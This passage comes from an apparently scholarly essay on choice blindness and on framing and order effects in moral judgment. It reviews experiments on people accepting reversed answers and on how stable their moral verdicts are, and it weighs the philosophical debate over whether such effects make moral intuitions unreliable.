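Most of the later experiments used political statements rather than moral ones, and the difference could matter. People often take their political opinions from a party, for example, and may remember the party's position even if they forget their own answer. But some statements in the moral survey were also political, so the two kinds overlap.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey of 160 voters before the 2010 Swedish election. It covered 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as gasoline taxes. While each participant filled in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared another that favored the other side, then stuck it over the original. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén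 and colleagues, 2018) reports two runs of an experiment, with 140 and 232 people, in which a tablet moved two of each participant's answers to the other side of the scale. *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017) describes a similar experiment with questionnaire answers that were neither moral nor political.

| Experiment | Type of answer | Altered answers that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Choice between faces | At most 26% |
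| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral opinions | 47% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Political opinions | 22% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2018 | Political opinions | 48% and 50% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2020, on paper | Ratings of candidates | 12% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2020, online | Ratings of candidates | 41% |
| *Self-delivered misinformation*, 2017 | Other questionnaire answers | 61% |

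The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 experiments moved answers toward the middle of the scale, which is less obvious than reversing them, and some experiments counted suspicions that people reported only afterward. But studies using several methods have found that people miss many changes to their answers and catch a good number. The detection rate in the moral survey is near the upper end of the range, so there is no sign that people notice changes to their moral opinions less often than changes to other answers.

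### Which reversals do people catch?

In the moral survey, participants were more likely to notice a reversal if they had agreed or disagreed strongly with the statement. The correlation was 0.25 for principles and 0.45 for current issues. Even so, participants missed 31.4 percent of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Reversal also changes stronger answers more, since a 1 becomes a 9 but a 4 only becomes a 6. Hall and colleagues point out that people with strong opinions may have noticed more for this reason. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the larger change from the effect of holding a stronger opinion.

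People's descriptions of themselves poorly predicted whether they noticed reversals. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing them, and age, gender and time spent on the questionnaire made no difference. Politically active participants noticed more reversals of current issues than of principles. But in the Swedish election survey, people who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, missed as many changes as everyone else.

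In their 2018 experiments, Strandberg and colleagues asked about confidence in each answer separately, which was more informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence in the first experiment was 70 for the answers that people corrected and 56 for those they accepted. In the second, the averages were 77 and 58. The second experiment also included three math puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and people who solved more of them corrected more reversals. Philosophers do unusually well on such puzzles, so they might catch more reversals than most people, but these experiments did not test them as a group.

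### Politeness, misreading and weak opinions

Some participants may have noticed the change and kept quiet to avoid embarrassing the experimenter. To make corrections easy in the moral survey, Hall and colleagues told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. Participants could also blame a slip of the pen instead of accusing anyone of cheating. In the final interview, those who had defended a reversed opinion could avoid some embarrassment by claiming that they had noticed.

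In the 2020 experiments, online participants corrected 41 percent of the changes, compared with 12 percent of those that participants discussed face to face. Politeness could explain part of the gap, because the online participants had no experimenter in front of them to offend. Strandberg and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that people have more reason to trust a paper form as a record of what they wrote, because everyone has seen software go wrong but a form doesn't normally change by itself. Online participants still let 59 percent of the changes stand, even though they had instructions to check their answers. Some may have clicked through without reading, which would count as acceptance.

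Misreading is easier to rule out as the reason people missed the reversals. A participant might have misread the original statement, so that the reversal restored the answer she meant to give. But if this happened often, people's explanations of their unaltered answers would also have contradicted their ratings, and those explanations mostly supported the ratings. Few participants probably misread the reversed version, because they read it aloud and the experimenter then repeated what their rating implied.

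It is more plausible that many participants had no firm opinion to remember. The confidence ratings support this explanation, and so does an earlier finding, cited in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), that people noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. People can remember whether they cheated, but they may have to work out each time whether harming the innocent is ever permissible, and they could reach a different answer.

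This explanation has limits too. In the moral survey, participants' original ratings of the statements whose reversal they accepted averaged 2.8 or 7.2, more than halfway from the midpoint to the end of the scale. Experiments that tried to make people care more have had mixed results. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that adolescents and children were no better at noticing a reversal when the choice was more relevant to them.

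Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that people who accept a reversal never had a real opinion, because it would mean that about half of the Swedish population had no view on the most prominent moral issues in the news, and would cast doubt on most opinion surveys. Those consequences are unwelcome, but they don't show that the conclusion is false. A more moderate possibility is that people have real views about the considerations on each side, but haven't already decided how to weigh them against each other. To work out where they stand, they use whatever evidence they have, including what they seem to have written a few minutes ago, and a form someone filled in by hand is usually good evidence of what they think. Strandberg and colleagues defended an account of this kind in 2018, and argued that such an inference is not irrational.

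### Shouldn't the reversed answer feel wrong?

According to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and people find reasons for them afterward. The moral survey seems to support the claim about reasons, since participants found reasons for whatever answer they saw. It fits the claim about intuitions less well because, as Hall and colleagues observe, a participant with a strong gut feeling about surveillance should have felt that something was wrong when she saw the opposite view presented as her own.

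In *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?*, Vranka and Bahník (2016) tried to reconcile the model with choice blindness. Participants judged whether various actions were wrong, then reread some of the descriptions and saw the opposite of their answer. Half saw the false answer while rereading, and half only after finishing. The second group had time to experience their intuition again before seeing the answer, so Vranka and Bahník expected them to reject it more often, but found no difference.

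This experiment is the closest to the moral survey because participants judged whether specific acts were wrong, as they do in trolley experiments. The result counts against the idea that people accept a false answer only because it interferes with their intuition. But the experiment only failed to find a difference, and an intuition might have an effect too small for it to detect.

### Did people notice without saying so?

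Choice blindness researchers usually infer that participants who don't mention a swap didn't notice it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* challenges that inference with two computer experiments on 64 people. Participants chose the more beautiful of two photographs, or the more attractive of two faces. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer then showed them the rejected picture for five seconds and asked them to explain their choice. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers told participants about the swaps, showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped.

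| | Color photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that participants identified later | 83% | 29% |
| Unaltered pairs that participants wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |
| Pupils widened more for unreported swaps than for unaltered choices | Yes | Yes |

The memory test is not conclusive by itself, because a participant might remember discussing one photograph, see that she prefers the other, and only then work out that the computer had swapped them. People's unprompted comments are better evidence. Before the researchers explained anything, 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned that they had seen pictures they did not choose. Of the ten people who had reported no swaps during the experiment, nine said afterward that they took the wrong pictures to be part of the task, and eight said that they had given reasons for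 choosing them anyway. So people can fluently explain a choice they know they didn't make.

The pupil measurements are harder to interpret. In the experiment with faces, pupils also widened for swaps that participants neither reported nor identified later. This suggests that the swaps affected them somehow, but not that they were aware of them. Pärnamets (2015) compared eye movements and pupil size in noticed and unnoticed swaps in *Observing and manipulating preferences in real time*. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Pärnamets and colleagues (2023) found that pupils widened even when people accepted a swap, though less than when they corrected it. They attributed this to mental effort without awareness. Rieznik and colleagues (2017) similarly found, in a political experiment in Argentina, that people were less confident about altered answers even when they failed to detect the change.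 *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* calls this "unconscious detection of self-deception".

Some earlier experiments with pictures probably exaggerated how much people miss. This criticism applies less to the moral survey, because its participants saw two altered answers on paper, while those in the computer experiments saw eight wrong pictures and could easily suspect a glitch. Hall and colleagues also asked people directly whether they had felt something was wrong, and report that those who said no were surprised and curious when they saw how the trick worked. In the 2005 experiment with faces, most people who reported nothing then predicted that they would notice a swap, which would be odd if they had just noticed one. But none of this measures awareness during the moral survey, and some of its participants may have knowingly defended a view that was not theirs.

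If people are only playing along, they should return to their real opinions when they fill in a new questionnaire. Researchers have tested this for faces and political opinions. The moral survey provides no evidence on this, because Hall and colleagues revealed the trick as soon as each participant finished.

### How long does a reversal last?

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had participants choose between faces, swapped some of the pictures, and later asked for new choices and ratings. People gave higher ratings to the faces they had rejected and were more likely to choose them the second time. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) also found stronger preferences for the rejected faces immediately after the choice, but Strandberg and colleagues report that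 the effect was gone a week later.

In Strandberg and colleagues' 2018 experiments, changes in political opinions lasted longer. The statements covered issues such as whether the Swedish state should take back control of schools from local governments. Some participants only had to confirm what their altered rating meant, while others also had to give reasons for it. Everyone rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and after about a week. The table shows how far their ratings moved toward the altered rating on a 100-millimeter scale.

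| Answers compared | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted reversals, confirmed only | About 20 mm | About 10 mm |
| Accepted reversals, with reasons given | About 30 mm | About 20 mm |
| All altered answers, relative to unaltered ones: first experiment | 12.8 mm | 4.6 mm |
| All altered answers, relative to unaltered ones: second experiment | 12.1 mm | 7.3 mm |

A week after accepting a reversal, people still answered on the opposite side of the scale from their original answer in 41 percent of cases in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second. Unaltered answers switched sides in 12 and 17 percent of cases. This suggests that people had not only been humoring the experimenter, although some may have remembered what they said when they accepted the reversal and wanted to be consistent.

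The first two rows of the table probably overstate the lasting effect, because people tended to accept reversals of opinions they were unsure about, and such opinions are likely to change more over a week anyway. The last two rows avoid this problem because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter, and these rows include the answers that people corrected. In those rows, one false answer still shifted opinions by a modest 5 to 7 millimeters or so a week later, though participants had seen it only once and nobody had tried to persuade them.

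The same caution applies to the effect of giving reasons. Among accepted reversals, people who had given reasons moved about 10 millimeters further than those who had not. But they had also corrected more of the altered answers (53 percent compared with 44 in the first experiment, and 56 compared with 46 in the second), so the reversals they accepted may have concerned weaker opinions. When all the altered answers are included, giving reasons added only about 3 millimeters, which could be due to chance. People who spoke for longer in defense of a false answer also did not change their minds more. These experiments therefore don't establish that people persuade themselves by arguing for an opinion they never held, though it is plausible.

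Altered answers can also influence how people intend to vote. In Hall and colleagues' election survey, the experimenter added up each participant's answers to show which coalition they favored, and 92 percent accepted a total distorted by the alterations. They then marked their voting intention again. It moved an average of 15.9 millimeters toward the side favored by the false total, compared with 1.7 millimeters among people with unaltered answers (d of about 0.66).

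Hall and colleagues say that as many as 48 percent were willing to consider changing sides, but that figure includes people who had been undecided from the start. Ten percent switched from one coalition to the other, and 19 percent went from supporting one to being undecided. These changes happened within a single session before the election, so they don't show how anyone voted. The experiment in Argentina found no change in voting intentions.

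In the 2020 experiments, altered ratings of Clinton and Trump did not change people's overall opinion of the candidates either. In New York, 94 percent of participants justified a total that made them look open-minded, then rated the candidates' competence much as the control group did. Online, both candidates' supporters still favored their own candidate. Most voters probably had a settled preference by then and didn't need to work it out from their ratings of individual traits. Something similar may have happened in the Swedish election survey, where about half of those whose voting intention did not change said they had ignored the total because of their ideology or how they had voted before.

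## How unreliable does this make moral judgment?

A judgment can be open to influence and still be right most of the time. People misjudge distances in fog, but that isn't a reason to distrust eyesight in general. The experiments' implications for ethics depend on how often wording or order changes a judgment, and on how much error is too much.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that there is too much error for people to trust their moral intuitions without an argument. By an intuition he means a moral belief that a person doesn't infer from other beliefs, such as the immediate conviction that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. Some intuitionists think such beliefs need no further support if a reliable process produces them, and others if they follow the right kind of reflection or simply strike people as true. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, which Demaree-Cotton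 sets out, threatens all of these views. He counts order effects as framing effects, so "presentation" covers both here:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, then those intuitions are not justified without support from inference.
2. If presentation affects moral intuitions in some circumstances, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
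3. Presentation affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without support from inference.

The argument doesn't require knowing whether flipping the switch is wrong, because two contradictory verdicts can't both be true. But the step in premise 2 from intuitions sometimes going wrong to their being unreliable depends on how often they go wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't commit to an exact limit, but he says that a belief is not justified if it is reasonable to think it has a 45 percent chance of being false.

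### Would 80 percent of judgments stay the same?

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. She says a frame determines a belief if the person would have formed an incompatible belief if only the frame had been different. She argues that intuitions are unreliable only if frames are likely enough to determine them, and points out that Sinnott-Armstrong never estimated this likelihood.

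She based her own estimate on the difference between groups. In Haidt and Baron's experiment on the dishonest car seller, 88 percent of people in one order and 66 percent in the other rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger. From this 22-point difference, she inferred a 78 percent chance that a random participant would have given the same answer in the other order. She repeated the calculation for 30 statistically significant effects from published experiments, most of them order effects. The chance of the same answer ranged from 60 to 96 percent and averaged 80 percent.

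Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 percent reliability is probably enough for an initial justification that later evidence could overturn. It is well above the 55 percent that Sinnott-Armstrong treats as inadequate. She also suspects that 80 percent underestimates the reliability of moral intuitions in general, because some judgments seem immune to certain framing effects and many of the experiments used unusual, difficult dilemmas.

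Demaree-Cotton considers several objections, including that a moral judgment outside the laboratory may face many influences at once. If three independent influences each had a 20 percent chance of changing the judgment, the chance that at least one would change it would be 49 percent. She replies that nobody had tested how such influences combine.

She also suggests in a note that the errors might be more tolerable if they all ran in one direction. Judging Push first makes people more reluctant to flip the switch, but doesn't seem to make anyone approve of an act that is really impermissible. This offers limited comfort, because if flipping the switch is right, a person who wrongly refuses lets five people die to spare one.

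### What the difference between groups can hide

McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that we cannot tell from a difference between two groups how likely a randomly chosen person's judgment is to depend on the frame. They are right, and we can work out how much this matters.

Suppose a share p of people say yes under one version and a share q say yes under the other. Let a be the share who would say yes under both. Then p − a would say yes only under the first version and q − a only under the second, so a share p + q − 2a would answer the two versions differently. The experiment measures p and q but not a.

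The value of a can't be larger than the smaller of p and q, so the share who would answer differently is at least |p − q|. Nor can a be below zero, or below p + q − 1, because the share who say yes at least once, p + q − a, can't exceed 1. The share who would answer differently is therefore at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

For the car seller, the range is 22 to 46 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other results, including philosophers' choices in the disease problem (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015).

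| Judgment | Agreement under the two versions | Would answer differently, at least | Would answer differently, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% and 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Flipping the switch is acceptable (Lanteri and colleagues) | 94% and 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Pushing the man is acceptable (Lanteri and colleagues) | 46% and 48% | 2% | 94% |
| Karl should not turn the trolley in Switch (Wiegmann and colleagues) | 32% and 68% | 36% | 100% |
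| The risky program is the one to choose (philosophers) | 32% and 79% | 47% | 89% |

The range of people whose answers could have changed is narrow when nearly everyone gives the same answer and very wide when opinion is evenly split. Demaree-Cotton cites Push as a case that is immune to order effects, and the averages do hardly move. The group figures are still compatible with order changing almost everyone's answer, with about as many people moving toward approval as away from it, though this is unlikely. A small average effect doesn't rule out widespread changes either. If opinion is evenly split overall, the average effect of wording after correction for publication bias would produce roughly 55 percent approval under one wording and 45 percent under the other, which is compatible with anything from 10 to 100 percent of people changing their answer.

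Demaree-Cotton's figure is always the minimum in this range. It is correct only if nobody moves against the general trend. She assumes this in an aside, where she doesn't expect anyone whose answer went against the frame they saw to have answered differently under the other frame. This is fairly plausible for wording, because it would be strange to choose the gamble when a program is described as saving lives and the safe option when it is described in terms of deaths. It is less obvious for order, because an earlier case might make a later one seem worse to some people and better by comparison to others.

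### From changed answers to wrong answers

Comparing Demaree-Cotton's 80 percent with Sinnott-Armstrong's 55 percent is misleading, because a changed answer is not the same as an error. Someone who would give contradictory answers under two versions is wrong under exactly one of them, so if she is equally likely to meet either version, she is wrong half the time. The 22 to 46 percent who would change their answer about the car seller would therefore give wrong answers in 11 to 23 percent of all cases. For framing alone to produce an error rate of 45 percent, 90 percent of people would have to change their answer, which is slightly more than the highest possible figure for the philosophers.

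This makes intuitions look more reliable, but it counts only the errors that a change of presentation would expose. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that people can be consistently wrong, so consistent answers are not necessarily reliable. In Push, for example, about 47 percent of people approved of pushing in either order. If there is one correct answer, at least 47 percent of the answers must be wrong, even if order never changed anybody's mind.

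Disagreement between people therefore proves more error in Push than any average order effect does. But when people disagree, each side can think the other is mistaken. Someone who learns that she would have answered differently after reading the cases in another order can't blame anyone else's judgment, so the argument from framing is harder to dismiss than ordinary disagreement.

### Showing the same people both versions

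Recruiting more participants would make the estimates of p and q more precise, but it wouldn't show how many people say yes to both versions. Researchers must give both versions to the same people and count how many answer differently, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out even in a within-subjects average.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran an experiment of this kind in 2021 on four types of moral framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. This is a narrower claim than Sinnott-Armstrong's position in 2008, when he thought the evidence cast doubt on moral intuitions in general. They also described all earlier work on moral framing as between-subjects. That is too strong, because McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles on positive and negative wording that used within-subjects designs.

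*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment in which 1,313 people each judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases. Their first answers were inconsistent in 62 percent of the 6,565 pairs. This figure does not measure how often people contradicted themselves outright, because any difference between the two answers on a six-point scale counted as an inconsistency. The average gap was only about one point per pair, so many of these people probably condemned both acts, or approved of both, with slightly different firmness.

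Within-subjects experiments also need a baseline for how often people change their answers when the wording stays the same. Suppose 30 percent of people answer a question differently when they see it reworded a week later. If 14 percent would have changed their answer even with the original wording, the new wording accounts for only about 16 percentage points.

### How often do answers change by themselves?

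*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer and colleagues, 2017), the first direct study of this question, surveyed 122 adults twice, at least eight days apart. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, participants judged each time whether an action was morally appropriate in the same five dilemmas, in which someone sacrifices one thing of value to save another. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was .66, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to the others. Helzer and colleagues called these judgments highly consistent.

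A correlation doesn't show how many people changed sides, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted them in a 2022 study. They asked 288 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, about six dilemmas in which an agent could kill one person to save others. Participants rated whether the agent should do it on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "neither". Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas in the same order, with only the characters' names changed, so neither wording nor order can explain much of the change in their ratings.

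The average correlation for individual dilemmas was .66, the same as in the 2017 result. This is partly a coincidence, because Helzer's team had averaged five answers, which usually cancels out some of the random variation. The table shows how many people crossed the midpoint between sessions, including between the second session and a third, which 241 people completed a week later.

| Dilemma | What the agent would do | Correlation, first and second sessions | Reversed by the second session | Reversed between second and third |
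|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Redirect poisonous gas toward one worker | .55 | 20% | 16% |
| Shark | Lure a shark toward one swimmer | .62 | 16% | 17% |
| Expedition | Kill one fellow hostage so that the others can escape | .66 | 16% | 15% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | .74 | 12% | 10% |
| Footbridge | Push a man in front of a railroad car | .72 | 10% | 7% |
| Transplant | Kill a patient for his organs | .61 | 8% | 6% |

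On average, 14 percent of answers reversed by the second session. The ratings that reversed moved by an average of 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale, so these people weren't just wavering around the midpoint. Another 11 percent of answers moved onto or off the midpoint. Answers to Gas and Shark, the two dilemmas most like Switch, were among the least stable, while answers to Footbridge were among the most stable. This fits the suggestion that order affects Switch more than Push because people hold their view of Switch less firmly.

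The low figure for Transplant needs to be interpreted with some caution, because few people can reverse their answer when almost everybody disapproves of an act. The correlation for Transplant was also no better than average.

Demaree-Cotton worried that an average of 20 percent might hide a group of people whose judgments always depend on the frame. Instability over time was fairly widespread. Between the first two sessions, 46 percent of participants reversed no answers, 33 percent reversed one, 16 percent reversed two, and about 5 percent reversed more. But nobody has shown that susceptibility to framing follows the same pattern.

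### Did people change their minds for a reason?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used the third session to look for signs that people had changed their minds for reasons. If they had, their new answers should have lasted. Instead, people who had revised an answer between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of revising again between the second and third, compared with people who hadn't. This is good evidence that many views were unsettled, though checking whether people's third answers matched their second or went back to their first would be a more direct test.

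Scores on a test of open-minded thinking did not predict how often people changed their judgments, although people who like to reconsider their opinions should also have changed more often. People who enjoy difficult thinking made slightly more revisions, and people who did better on math puzzles made slightly fewer, but both relationships were very weak.

Participants' own reports make it difficult to read these results as a week of moral learning. Nearly half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, but only 16 percent said that this had changed their mind about any of them. That 16 percent made hardly more than their share of the changes, accounting for 17 percent of all the changes in rating between the first two sessions and 19 percent of the revisions. People are not always good at reporting why they changed, so these answers don't rule out reasons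 they had forgotten.

Carelessness could explain some of the change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong removed people who failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, but someone can pass that check and still answer a dilemma without much thought. But the problem does not seem limited to unusual dilemmas. In earlier research, people's agreement with general moral statements about harm, fairness, loyalty and similar concerns at one time correlated with their agreement at a later time at between .46 and .82.

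These reversals add to the error that framing produces. If 14 percent of people contradict an earlier verdict without learning anything relevant, then at least 7 percent of the verdicts are wrong. The reversals also make it harder to believe that a change of wording shifts everyone's verdicts in the same direction, since people who change their verdicts when the wording stays the same presumably do so in both directions. If verdicts shift in both directions, the share of people who would answer differently on two occasions is larger than Demaree-Cotton's minimum, although wording does not cause all of the differences.

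### Stable intuitions that conflict

Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, disputes that these findings show small influences easily change moral judgments. Psychologists used to think that sitting at a dirty desk or holding a hot drink could transform people's judgments without their noticing. Many experiments on this kind of social priming have since failed to replicate, while framing effects have replicated. Knobe argues that if people's judgments were unstable enough to explain framing effects, priming should work too.

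Knobe suggests that people instead have several stable intuitions that contradict one another. In the disease problem, he finds that he has three:

- The certain option is correct when the question mentions lives saved.
- The gamble is correct when the question mentions deaths.
- The correct answer can't differ between the two versions.

They can't all be true, but Knobe has all three at once, much as a person can still see a visual illusion after learning how it works. He compares this with the problem of moral luck. Many people blame a drunk driver more for hitting a child than for hitting a tree, but also think that luck can't affect how much blame someone deserves.

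Knobe's account doesn't make the three intuitions more reliable, since at least one of them must be false. But if a person's intuitions are stable and conflict, each answer accurately reports something she thinks, and the wording of the question determines which intuition she reports. If her judgments were unstable, her answer would tell us little about what she will think tomorrow.

In a comment on his own post, Knobe says we could distinguish the two accounts by finding out whether a frame temporarily keeps people from seeing the other perspective, or whether they feel the pull of both at once, as philosophers do with a paradox. Researchers could test this by showing people both versions together and asking how strongly each answer attracts them. Knobe's account predicts that people will still feel drawn to both answers when they compare them. It also predicts that people will give the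 same answer when they see the same wording twice, and a different answer when the wording changes.

Some of the evidence favors him. *Fallible but improvable* reports that when people could reconsider their answers, many inconsistencies remained, even among people who openly recognized them. We would expect this if the intuitions behave like an illusion, although some of these people may not have cared enough to change their answers. Dabbagh's finding that nearly everyone accepts the considerations on both sides of the trolley cases also supports this view.

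The 14 percent who reversed without any change of wording are a problem for the account in its pure form. The two explanations could be combined, since a person might always feel the pull of both the five lives and the one but weigh them differently from week to week. To test this, researchers could have people rate each consideration separately, give a verdict, and do both again a week later. If the ratings stay the same while the verdicts change, the intuitions are stable and only the weighing changes.

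### Changes in strength

Andow accepts for the sake of argument that people would usually give the same yes-or-no answer under another frame. He argues that framing would still be a problem, because moral philosophy also depends on how strong intuitions are. Suppose John and Jane both think that people with certain disabilities should get financial help from the state, and that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them. John feels strongly only about wrongful claims, and Jane only about helping disabled people. They share both intuitions, but they would probably design very different benefits systems.

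A temporary change in the strength of an intuition can also have lasting consequences. Andow imagines a student who every week has a class on reproductive ethics right before one on climate change and future generations. If the first class weakens her intuitions about what we owe future people, she may dismiss arguments she would otherwise take seriously. This could affect what she writes about and what she studies in graduate school. An influential paper that presents its main case in a slanted way could affect a whole field in the same way.

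This is a good reason to care about strength, but Andow's evidence doesn't clearly separate changes in strength from changes in answer. In the Loop case, one of his examples, agreement with turning the trolley averaged 3.82 on a six-point scale after Switch and 3.10 after Push. Those averages are on opposite sides of the midpoint, and Demaree-Cotton's table shows that the share who disagreed rose from 34 to 56 percent. The earlier case must have changed at least some participants' answers, not just how strongly they held them. Andow's figures from Wiegmann and colleagues have the same problem.

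In the data on stability over time, 49 percent of ratings changed between the first two sessions. About 25 percent of all ratings reversed or moved onto or off the midpoint, and about 24 percent changed in strength but stayed on the same side. If framing has a similar effect, a count of changed verdicts would miss about half of the changed ratings.

### Which intuitions need an argument?

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that the experiments make it reasonable to assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general, not just those about trolley cases. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau offers a counterexample, the belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child. He insists that no change of wording or context would shake this belief.

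He is surely right about that belief, and the bounds show why such cases are safer. If 99 percent of people condemn an act under either description, at most 2 percent would change their answer. Demaree-Cotton adds that, outside ethics, framing effects tend to shrink or vanish when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake in the question. But it is hard to know how many moral judgments are this safe. Lying about a used car is a fairly ordinary wrong, and order affected how people judged it. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that laypeople's rankings of medical treatments by how ethical they are also depend on how researchers ask for them, and warns that results from one task and one way of presenting cases may not tell us about moral judgment generally. This limit also applies to studies that find moral judgments to be stable.

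Framing can influence people's judgments about a topic without explaining the moral intuition that a critic wants to discredit. In 1998 Tamara Horowitz used prospect theory to argue that people think harming is worse than failing to help because they treat losses differently from forgone gains. Frances Kamm replied that these two distinctions are different. A person who drowns because nobody helps him suffers a loss, just as he would if somebody held him under. If we still judge the bystander less harshly than the killer, our attitude to losses can't be the whole reason.

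Sinnott-Armstrong would also say that if a person keeps trusting her intuition that flipping the switch is wrong because she learns that framing hardly affects intuitions of that kind, her intuition now depends on an inference. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because the belief about framing only removes a reason for doubt and doesn't support the claim that flipping the switch is wrong. In the same way, someone who sees a red wall and then learns that there is no red lamp in the room still believes that the wall is red because she sees it.

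That defense works only when the reason for doubt can be removed. This is possible for a strong and nearly universal conviction, but much harder for a verdict on Switch. Order seems to determine the answers of at least a sixth of people in one experiment and a third in another, and people's views may change within a week for no reason they can give. A person who approves of flipping the switch needs to know whether she would have approved after starting with Push. She can't work this out from the feeling that her verdict is obviously right, because she might have felt the same about the opposite verdict.

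## Does reflection reduce the effects?

A person who can't tell whether question order influenced her verdict on Switch might hope that thinking about it for longer would remove the influence. Any appeal to considered judgment assumes that it would. *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* observes that philosophers treat reflection as essential for double-checking their intuitions. Reflective equilibrium also depends on reflection.

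Some philosophers dismiss the experiments with an argument that *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) calls the reflection defence. Its first premise is that judgments about cases matter to philosophy only if they come from careful reflection. Its second is that experimenters have collected quick reactions instead. If both are true, the experiments are not evidence about the judgments philosophers rely on.

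The defence works only if reflection makes judgments depend less on wording and order. But "reflection" can mean taking more time, trying harder because of an instruction or a reward, comparing two versions of a case, or hearing arguments and other people's views. Researchers have tested all of these, but often didn't measure whether they reduced that dependence.

### A different verdict or a smaller gap?

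Reflection can change people's average judgment without reducing the effect of question order. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

| | Approve of flipping the switch, Switch first | Approve, Push first | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reflection | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| Reflection changes only the average verdict | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Reflection reduces only the order effect | 75% | 65% | 70% | 10 points |

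In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, as in the second row, reflection changed people's answers but left the influence of order about the same. If the researchers had used only one order, they could easily have assumed that the change was an improvement.

A reduction in an order effect is also much harder to detect than the effect itself. To find out whether reflection halves the gap, a researcher has to compare the gap among participants who reflected with the gap among those who didn't, each measured on half of the participants. This comparison has twice the margin of error of a single gap measured on everyone, and the difference she is looking for is half as large, so she needs about sixteen times as many people to get equally clear evidence. A small experiment that finds no reduction is therefore weak evidence that reflection doesn't reduce the effect.

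### More time to think

Most research on thinking time and moral judgment measures the average verdict. Much of it tests Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that quick, automatic thinking tends to produce judgments based on rights and duties, while slow, effortful thinking tends to produce judgments based on good and bad consequences. If Greene is right, people should be more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they think carefully than when they are in a hurry.

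Researchers have tested this by setting deadlines, enforcing delays or telling people to deliberate. Some have had participants memorize a pattern of dots while judging a dilemma, which leaves less attention for the dilemma, and others have tired or stressed participants beforehand. Across 68 such studies with 14,003 participants, extra thinking moved judgments in the direction Greene predicts by an average of 0.06 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). Small studies with results against the theory were largely missing, and correcting for this with trim and fill changed the average to −0.02.

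More thinking has little or no average effect on verdicts in these dilemmas, though individuals may still have changed their minds in opposite directions. The results also varied between studies more than chance would explain.

Reflection sometimes shifts average moral judgments. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a study in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences, which is not what Greene's theory predicts. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* describes an experiment in which some of the 508 participants had to wait and deliberate before deciding whether to punish someone. Results like these show that reflection can affect moral judgments, but not that it protects anyone from the effects of wording or order.

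The best evidence that time might reduce framing effects comes from a 1997 experiment by Sieck and Yates. *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) reports that participants had to contemplate a problem for 50 minutes before choosing, and also had to justify their choice. The wording of the disease problem then had less influence, although an 18-point difference remained. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that such a long delay may simply have distracted people from the original wording. If so, the reduction would be real, but it wouldn't show that reasoning had caused it.

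### Giving reasons and trying harder

LeBoeuf and Shafir ran a more systematic test with 365 Princeton students and seven framing problems. Half had to briefly justify each answer. All the students also completed a questionnaire on their "need for cognition", which measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Smith and Levin had reported in *Need for Cognition and Choice Framing Effects* (1996) that wording affected only people with low scores, and other researchers had started to treat this as established.

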